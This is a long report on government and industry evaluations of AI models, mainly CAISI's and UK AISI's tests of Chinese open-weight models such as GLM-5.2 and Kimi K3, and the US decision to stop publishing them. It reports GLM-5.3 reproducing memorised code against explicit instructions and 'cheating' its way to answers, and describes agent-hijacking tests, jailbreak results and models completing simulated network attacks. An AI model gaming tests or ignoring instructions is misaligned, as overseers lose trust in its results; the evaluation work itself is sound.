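A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. A model's odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because δ cancels. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, and a 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about three.

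V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The lead of 460 points for GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds. What that is worth depends on the task:

| V4 Pro's success rate on a task | GPT-5.5's predicted rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

If V4 Pro already summarises 95% of the hospital's notes correctly, the better model can add fewer than five percentage points, though those points may matter if the errors involve medication. On a very hard hacking task, the same lead means that the better model succeeds often, while V4 Pro rarely does.

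CAISI also converts points into months by plotting each country's best models by release date, drawing a line through each group and comparing when the lines reached the same level. In May 2026 it put the Chinese lag at about eight months. Other estimates differ, partly because they measure other things. UK AISI's range of four to seven months covers only the hacking ability of open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models in general, made by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The article suggests that limits on chips and on copying American models could widen the gap to nine months.

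The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. It works well if models that are better at mathematics are also better at hacking, but badly for a model that is excellent at one and poor at the other. It also lets CAISI estimate results it did not fully measure. For example, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% score on a set of 285 hacking puzzles from the puzzles it ran. CAISI marks the figure as an estimate, but a reader could easily omit that note when copying the number into another table.

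### The GLM-5.2 report as a worked profile

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and posted the results nine days later (CAISI, 2026). The full document, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long and has sections on overall capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards. Each section begins with a three-row table that lists, from top to bottom, CAISI's overall judgement, its test results and the developer's claims.

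This layout makes disagreements easy to find. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In the same row, CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. CAISI still agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

In the other three sections, the developer's row records that Z.ai published no results, so the hospital can tell a missing result from a good one. Such gaps are common. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers.

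CAISI prints most scores with a standard error, which shows how much a result might vary by chance.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from known flaws in Chrome | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | No score |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 32 (estimate) |
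| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |

The combined error of two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. A difference of less than about twice the combined error could easily be chance. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trails V4 Pro by 2.1 points and the combined error is 7.0, so the test doesn't show which is better. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trails Anthropic's Mythos Preview by 35.8 points, far more than twice the combined error of 1.4.

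GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CAISI counts the stages the model reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, so the score is not the percentage of attempts that broke into Chrome. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, GLM-5.2 never reached the last stage, which matters most to a victim.

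Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep rated the model more highly, finding it level with leading American models. The companies tested how well it investigates incidents and discovers flaws, whereas ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit a known flaw. The results are therefore compatible, and the companies' tests may matter more to a buyer who wants a model to defend a network.

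#### Which safeguards were on

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on rented servers rather than through Z.ai's online service. The results therefore apply better to the hospital's plan than to use of Z.ai's website. CAISI chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve the same one to customers. To check for mistakes in the set-up, it repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results.

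For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without their external filters, since a filter that blocks a hacking task would hide whether the model could do it. For the safeguard and hijacking tests, it left the filters on, as they are for the public. It added no filters to the Chinese models in any of these tests, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. All the models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them.

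Both choices are sensible, but they affect what the comparisons mean. The safeguard results, like the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, compare filtered closed models with unfiltered open-weight ones, so the filters may account for part of the difference. The 57.2 figure in the capability table is for a model the public could not use in that form.

#### Hijacking and misuse

GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking. For each scenario, CAISI chose whichever of 31 publicly available attacks had worked best in a trial, and none of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that repeatedly generates new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

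The result suggests that DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was not a property of Chinese or open-weight models in general. However, the harder test covered only one harmful task and one way of delivering the instructions. The hospital could reasonably conclude that GLM-5.2 will resist an attack copied from the internet, but it should still limit what the model can do with its email account.

The misuse tests were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 obviously malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI then gave it, which ask for working attacks without stating a criminal motive. An attacker who describes the work neutrally would therefore not need a jailbreak. Professional security testers also describe their work neutrally, so a model that refused all ten tasks would be of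 little use to them.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether it complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so the results are weak evidence of how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

#### What the report leaves out

CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. Testing such a version is possible. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later made one from GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, and that it could still do most ordinary tasks. The omission could matter a great deal for biology, but it matters less for hacking, because GLM-5.2 already complied with requests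 to build attacks.

The report is also a poor guide to marginal risk, meaning how much GLM-5.2's release added for an attacker. The natural baseline was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which people could already download, but its ExploitBench score is missing and its score on the hacking puzzles is an estimate. The report is more precise about how far GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview, which is not available to download.

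CAISI's report also omits most of Credo AI's nine categories. The hospital would find nothing in it about privacy, fairness, the accuracy of summaries, or how the model behaves after further training. CAISI never claimed to cover these subjects and wrote the report mainly for people concerned with national security. The sections on hacking and agents are thorough partly because the report leaves out the other subjects.

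### Kimi K3

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gave the public a few days' warning while Moonshot could still have changed its plans. The weights came out on schedule, as an interview in Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) confirms. UK AISI and CAISI had only a week to test the model, and could run only some of their tests because of how it was hosted.

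Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The best American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The American models also reached the final stage, arbitrary code execution, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. UK AISI and CAISI do not name the American models in the text, so readers can't easily check the comparison.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended organisations on its own once someone had told it to and given it access to the network.

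One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about how often the attack would work. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The success does prove that the model can carry out the attack, and an attacker with enough computing power can try many times. But the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that the designers had deliberately left open. A real hospital may have defenders and alarms that carry consequences, and it may not have such an open route.

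The same document gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, although CAISI had published 21.4 ± 0.9 six days earlier. The difference is about three times the standard error, and neither document explains it. It might come from a change in how the testers ran the benchmark. The standard errors in CAISI's reports describe only chance variation within one set-up, so a small gap between scores from different reports may mean nothing.

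Kimi K3's hacking scores looked weak compared with its general ones. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) notes that it was only three points behind the best closed American model on Artificial Analysis's broad index. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused its developer, Moonshot, of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, in this case Anthropic's. The Decoder suggests this could explain the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions and a model trained this way would learn little about hacking. The scores would also fit a different explanation, that Moonshot chose to focus on other abilities.

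No later CAISI assessment of a Chinese model appears to be public, although officials have evidently continued testing such models. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote in November 2026 that NIST had identified Z.ai's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but the committee gave no supporting scores.

The public has to rely on companies for assessments of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench and counted 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that open weights are dangerous, so an independent check would be valuable. The security firm Irregular provided a partial one. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 attack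 scenarios, the firm's best result for any open-weight model. If Anthropic's figures are right, the large gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in CAISI's July report had mostly closed within three months.

### Criticism of the assessments

The sharpest complaint about the 2025 DeepSeek assessment concerns its language. CAISI announced it with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". He added that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", a claim that benchmark scores can't establish and that would apply equally to a British or French model.

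Winsome Marketing's *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a marketing firm's blog post, argued that the rhetoric made it impossible to read the assessment as purely technical, while accepting that the findings might be correct. That argument seems right, but the post's suspicion about "election season" is weaker, since Americans elected neither a president nor a new Congress that year. Lutnick's confidence was also soon out of date. By September 2026, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, was calling the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

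The tone changed soon after the first assessment. In its December 2025 page on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI quotes no politician and credits the model with advancing what open-weight models could do. In the GLM-5.2 report, it calls the model's safeguards and security "mixed" and qualifies its main conclusions with "probably". The change may partly reflect the difference between a press release and a technical report, but CAISI also published more results that favoured the Chinese models.

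CAISI's tone has changed more than its assignment. The unit had been renamed by November 2026, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists assessing "adversary" systems among its duties, along with ensuring American dominance of international standards. These duties affect which models the unit profiles more than the scores it gives them. The main tables in the 2026 assessments compare Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones, so they would be little help to a hospital choosing between GLM-5.2 and an American open-weight model.

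#### The choice of models

Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out in the same week as the assessment. This was probably unavoidable, since the GLM-5.2 tests took three weeks. But Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" was therefore based on models that DeepSeek had already replaced.

MeriTalk (2025) noted that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. Including it might have made the American models look worse on safety. CAISI could defend its selection because it was comparing DeepSeek with leading American models. But the 8% figure describes only the three or four American models CAISI chose, and may not hold for others. Both headline security comparisons used DeepSeek's most secure model, which was fairer to DeepSeek than using a less secure one would have been.

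#### Cost

In 2025 CAISI said that one American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because the two models were in the same performance class, which is a fair basis for comparing prices. But GPT-5-mini was the only American model in the comparison, as Cybernews noted, so the headline that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" was too broad. MeriTalk then reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but if the American model costs 65 cents where DeepSeek's costs a dollar, DeepSeek's costs 54% more.

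Unlike the earlier cost comparison, CAISI's May 2026 comparison favoured the Chinese model. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met CAISI's criteria, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is good evidence that CAISI doesn't simply look for results that favour American companies. Neither comparison would be enough for the hospital to decide, because both used the prices that developers charge for online access, and a hospital that runs the model itself pays for servers, electricity and staff instead.

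#### Tests nobody else can repeat

CAISI has not published PortBench, its hijacking test, or its sets of malicious hacking and biology questions, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If CAISI made a mistake in one of them, neither Z.ai nor an independent researcher could find it. The problem is worse when a government is testing models from a country it regards as an adversary.

CAISI still has good reason to keep its tests secret. A developer can train on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and the score then measures memory. Irregular found this with GLM-5.3 when it asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, according to Help Net Security. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden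 it. Publishing the malicious requests could also help people who want to misuse a model.

CAISI uses public tests alongside its private ones, which makes its results easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic could run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, for example, because the test is public. CAISI also involved a second institution by working with UK AISI, a close ally, on Kimi K3. It could go further by publishing a few sample questions from each private test, or by retiring old questions and releasing them. In May 2026 it said it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report still gave only a short summary.

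Private tests also make CAISI's choice of set-up more important, because outsiders can't rerun the tests with a different one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task. This keeps comparisons fair but may lower the scores of a model that needs to process more, and an attacker would have no reason to keep to the limit.

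Neither the companies whose models CAISI tested nor the Chinese government appears to have replied publicly to any of the five assessments. Z.ai did not answer Axios' questions about the earlier tests of GLM-5.2 by Graphistry and Semgrep. It disclosed more about its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai also published the model's score on ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so a CAISI report on GLM-5.3 could have included that score in the developer's row on hacking.

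## The US decision to stop publishing model assessments

The joint report on Kimi K3, dated 23 July 2026, appears to be the last assessment of a named model that CAISI published. Reporters had heard weeks earlier that the White House wanted such publications to stop, but no official has announced that decision or explained it on the record. Readers can check some of the events below against public documents, but others depend on anonymous sources.

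| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Official announcement, later removed |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing before release | Published text |
| Early June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments | Unnamed sources |
| 17 and 23 July | CAISI publishes its findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | Published reports |
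| By 1 August | Officials finish the testing framework | Statement by an unnamed White House official |
| 4 August | Officials tell companies that the framework leaves out open-weight models | Unnamed sources |
| 16 October | CAISI, by now renamed CAISSI, publishes guidance on incidents | Published document |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the unit has stopped publishing research | News report |

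### The June halt and the July reports

Under the agreements of 5 May, the three companies were to give government scientists new models before release so they could look for security flaws. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement was gone from the department's website by 11 May. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* summarizes the missing page and gives CAISI's total as more than 40 completed evaluations. CAISI had published only a handful, so if that figure is right, it was keeping most of its results private even before the halt.

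The halt became known about a week after the order of 2 June. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, cites people familiar with the matter. They said officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. They also said the White House had told CAISI to take down the May announcement. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied on the record that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the administration was "working closely together". Her quoted remarks neither confirm nor deny the instruction.

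CAISI then published two more assessments in July, which is hard to reconcile with a halt. The pause may have ended early, but officials were still working on the testing framework, which was due on 1 August. They may instead have made an exception for Chinese models, because the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of those. An exception would explain the July assessments but not the lack of a report on GLM-5.3 since then. The instruction may also have been less strict than the Journal's sources believed. No public document or named official has established which explanation is correct.

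The evidence for a halt after 23 July is better. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that the unit had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, a NIST page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as the unit's news, but this is only weak support because the page omits the later Kimi K3 report and so can't be a complete list.

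The agency's wording is slightly too broad, because the unit still publishes guidance. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the unit issued on 16 October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices cover how developers should prepare for and respond to AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. One is to share details of such incidents with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The guidance may help a developer run its tests safely, but a hospital choosing a model would learn nothing from it about any particular model.

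Congress also began asking questions before August, the date given by the Associated Press. The June *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd already cites the Journal's article. It argues that open findings help other researchers and praises CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models.

CAISI's reports had been delayed before. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results "languish[ed]" for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The official cites Kimi K3 as proof that speed is possible, since the British and American testers assessed it within days.

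### What the order asks of developers

In his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump tells several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have crossed that threshold, after consulting other officials.

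Developers can then voluntarily ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. The public might have to wait longer, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

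The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI has no named role, although the agencies must consult the director of NIST, its parent institute.

The order doesn't require anyone to publish results. Officials may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which doesn't cover hospitals. Elsewhere in the order, Trump includes rural hospitals among the critical infrastructure operators that should get better access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital could therefore receive a powerful model through a government programme without seeing the government's assessment of it.

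NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service also warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

### The framework nobody outside has seen

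A separate framework sets out the details of the voluntary process. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so companies have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling developers they would know when they were making one. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the framework.

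People briefed on the meetings described some of its contents to reporters. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, and that the last two terms had no clear definition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and even the developer's employees would have limited access.

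The claim that open-weight models are exempt is well supported but not officially confirmed. Axios reports the exemption, as do *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal report (Mitchell, 2026), and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026). All three rely on unnamed people who knew about the same meetings, so they may not be fully independent. The published order contains no such exemption, and without access to the framework, outsiders cannot check its wording. Mitchell adds that officials were considering whether to include open-weight models later.

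Nolan reports that some companies that publish weights are unsure whether they could submit a model, and worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A hospital should be wary of treating participation as approval, because the framework as described includes no published grade and the review focuses on security threats.

The exemption makes practical sense for Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with the US government. But testing a downloadable model doesn't require the developer's cooperation, so the halt removes information about the models that the new process doesn't cover.

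### Reasons for secrecy

According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The White House official who spoke to Axios on 3 August said that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast [it] to everyone". That is true, and NIST's description of CAISI's job as leading "unclassified evaluations" does not oblige the unit to publish them either.

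The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, which developers could train on, and for the threshold, because a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works.

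An agency can also publish a model's scores while keeping the test questions secret, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2's PortBench scores. Some scores may be sensitive, since a table of hacking results could help a criminal choose which model to download. But criminals can run the public tests on an open-weight model themselves, while a hospital probably lacks the staff to do so.

Another argument for not publishing is that developers will share more if the government keeps their secrets. The order promises suitable protection for confidential information and intellectual property. A company that hands over an unreleased model would reasonably want to fix its flaws before anyone described them in public. This may justify delaying or shortening a report on a new OpenAI model, but it doesn't justify withholding one on GLM-5.3, which the government can assess using only the published weights.

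It is also unclear whether developers wanted CAISI to stop publishing model assessments. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI had spoken to administration officials about preserving the unit's power. OpenAI also publicly called for the unit to have more resources and responsibilities. These efforts supported a strong testing unit but did not amount to a request that it publish everything it finds.

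### Independence, money and leadership

Critics of the halt worry that officials could suppress or soften findings for political reasons. Two former government officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that such consequential decisions should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and money.

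The concern is that outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone altered a finding, though there is no public evidence that anyone has. Researchers can at least compare a published report's conclusions with its scores, as critics did when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversold the 2025 DeepSeek results.

The unit is not in a strong position to resist pressure. In April the White House removed the unit's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Anonymous officials quoted by the Journal linked his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also the unit's acting director.

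The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, counts $15 million for the year because it includes half of a two-year loan, and puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

Transformer also reports that CAISI's tests had little influence on the government's decisions about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Putting them in law would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI or change its purpose, but Congress would need to add a duty to publish if it wanted the reports to resume.

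### Unpredictable access and uninformed buyers

The June decisions also drew the complaint that companies and their customers can't predict when the government will restrict a model. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government used export controls to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with Anthropic on their security before letting them return. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

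On 3 August, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, argued that an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" encourages buyers to choose Chinese open-weight models, MeriTalk reports. The restrictions on Anthropic had applied to every foreign national, even inside the United States, so a hospital that relied on Fable 5 could suddenly have had to stop nurses who were foreign nationals from using it. No government can switch off an open-weight model that already runs on the hospital's servers. The senators' argument is therefore plausible, although they offered no measure of how many buyers had changed their minds.

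Some critics who would normally disagree about regulation all objected to the framework's secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies can't protect the public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rejected "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Publishing the criteria would answer most of these complaints, even if every test result stayed secret.

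Buyers also need the results, and without new ones, people are already relying on old ones. In a report covered by The Washington Times (2026) on 18 June, a think tank urged the government to publish national security risk assessments of advanced Chinese systems. To show the danger, it cited CAISI's 12-fold hijacking figure for DeepSeek, although CAISI had measured it on a 2025 model and had not repeated the test on V4 Pro. GLM-5.2's much better result came out a month later. Without new reports, a hospital may reject a safe model or trust an unsafe one based on outdated figures.

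### A public report with a classified annex

The government could publish what is safe to publish and put the rest in a classified annex, which only readers with security clearance may see. The five senators asked the administration to respond in this form within 30 days, though their questions were about the policy on access to models, not test results. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China also used a classified annex for their joint report on Chinese models, published on 20 November.

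The public part of a model assessment could give the scores, the test conditions and the overall judgement. The annex could hold the working exploits, the most effective jailbreaks and anything learned from spies. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows that the public part can be useful without such material. An annex also lets cleared officials and members of Congress check whether the public summary is fair, which they couldn't do if the sensitive parts were deleted.

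Splitting an assessment into a public part and an annex works badly when the public part makes a claim that only the annex could support. An example is the House report's fifth finding, that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable and that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a column first published by Lawfare, calls the report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks to companies that use these models. He points out that any AI system can have hard-to-detect flaws, wherever it was made.

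His criticism is fair for the public text. The classified annex may contain strong evidence of hidden behaviour or none, and a hospital cannot tell which. It would need to know which models behave differently, under what conditions, and whether American open-weight models do the same.

The report is more specific about criminals. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other in late September and early October. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This evidence of misuse is a reason for a hospital to improve its defences, but it doesn't show that a hospital would be less safe if it used a DeepSeek model to summarise notes. Banning the model from American offices would not stop attackers from using it.

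The committees' 12 recommendations mostly concern adoption. Besides a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, the committees want the models removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. Trump's order counts rural hospitals as critical infrastructure operators, so a rural hospital that uses GLM-5.2 on patient records might have to replace it.

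Such rules are hard to follow or enforce if nobody knows where the models are. One group of recommendations is therefore headed "Know What Is Running", and the committees' first finding is that Chinese models are already widely used but difficult to track. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August, 60% of the American requests it handled, measured by the amount of text, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to try different models, so the share for all American companies could be lower. But the figure also excludes models that companies run on their own machines, as the hospital plans to do.

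The committees could examine only a few companies closely. Through documents and briefings, they learned that Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support and that DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. DoorDash told them that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed, and treats all model output as untrusted. Uren finds this reassuring, and the hospital could adopt both practices whichever model it chose.

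Even with these habits and a good inventory of models, the hospital wouldn't know how often GLM-5.3 follows instructions hidden in an email. CAISI measured this for GLM-5.2, but if it has also done so for GLM-5.3, the hospital can't see the result.

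## The UK AI Security Institute's published evaluations

The British government kept publishing assessments of named models after its American counterpart apparently stopped. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) was set up in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. Most of the models named in its recent reports are closed American ones. The hospital could use these models only as a customer, but it also has to worry about criminals who get access to similar ones.

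Some of AISI's reports cover one named model or compare a few, while its Frontier AI Trends Report combines results from many models without naming them. Developers also include AISI's findings in their own system cards. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) mentions some when discussing OpenAI's card for that model. A system card can give buyers these findings on the day of release, but the developer decides what goes into it and can change it later. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, according to the card's change log. The revision added limitations, including a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

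### Access without legal powers

AISI tests closed models under voluntary agreements that give it access before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Developers let it send requests to a model through an API. The version it tests may have different safeguards from the public one. AISI often can't train the model further, which is one reason it thinks its results may underestimate what models can do.

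No law lets AISI compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). This weakness became apparent in September 2026, when Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

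On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that the testing would continue but, according to The Indian Express, said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* the same month. It describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across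 many machines.

AISI therefore built The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack that Kimi K3 completed once in July. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

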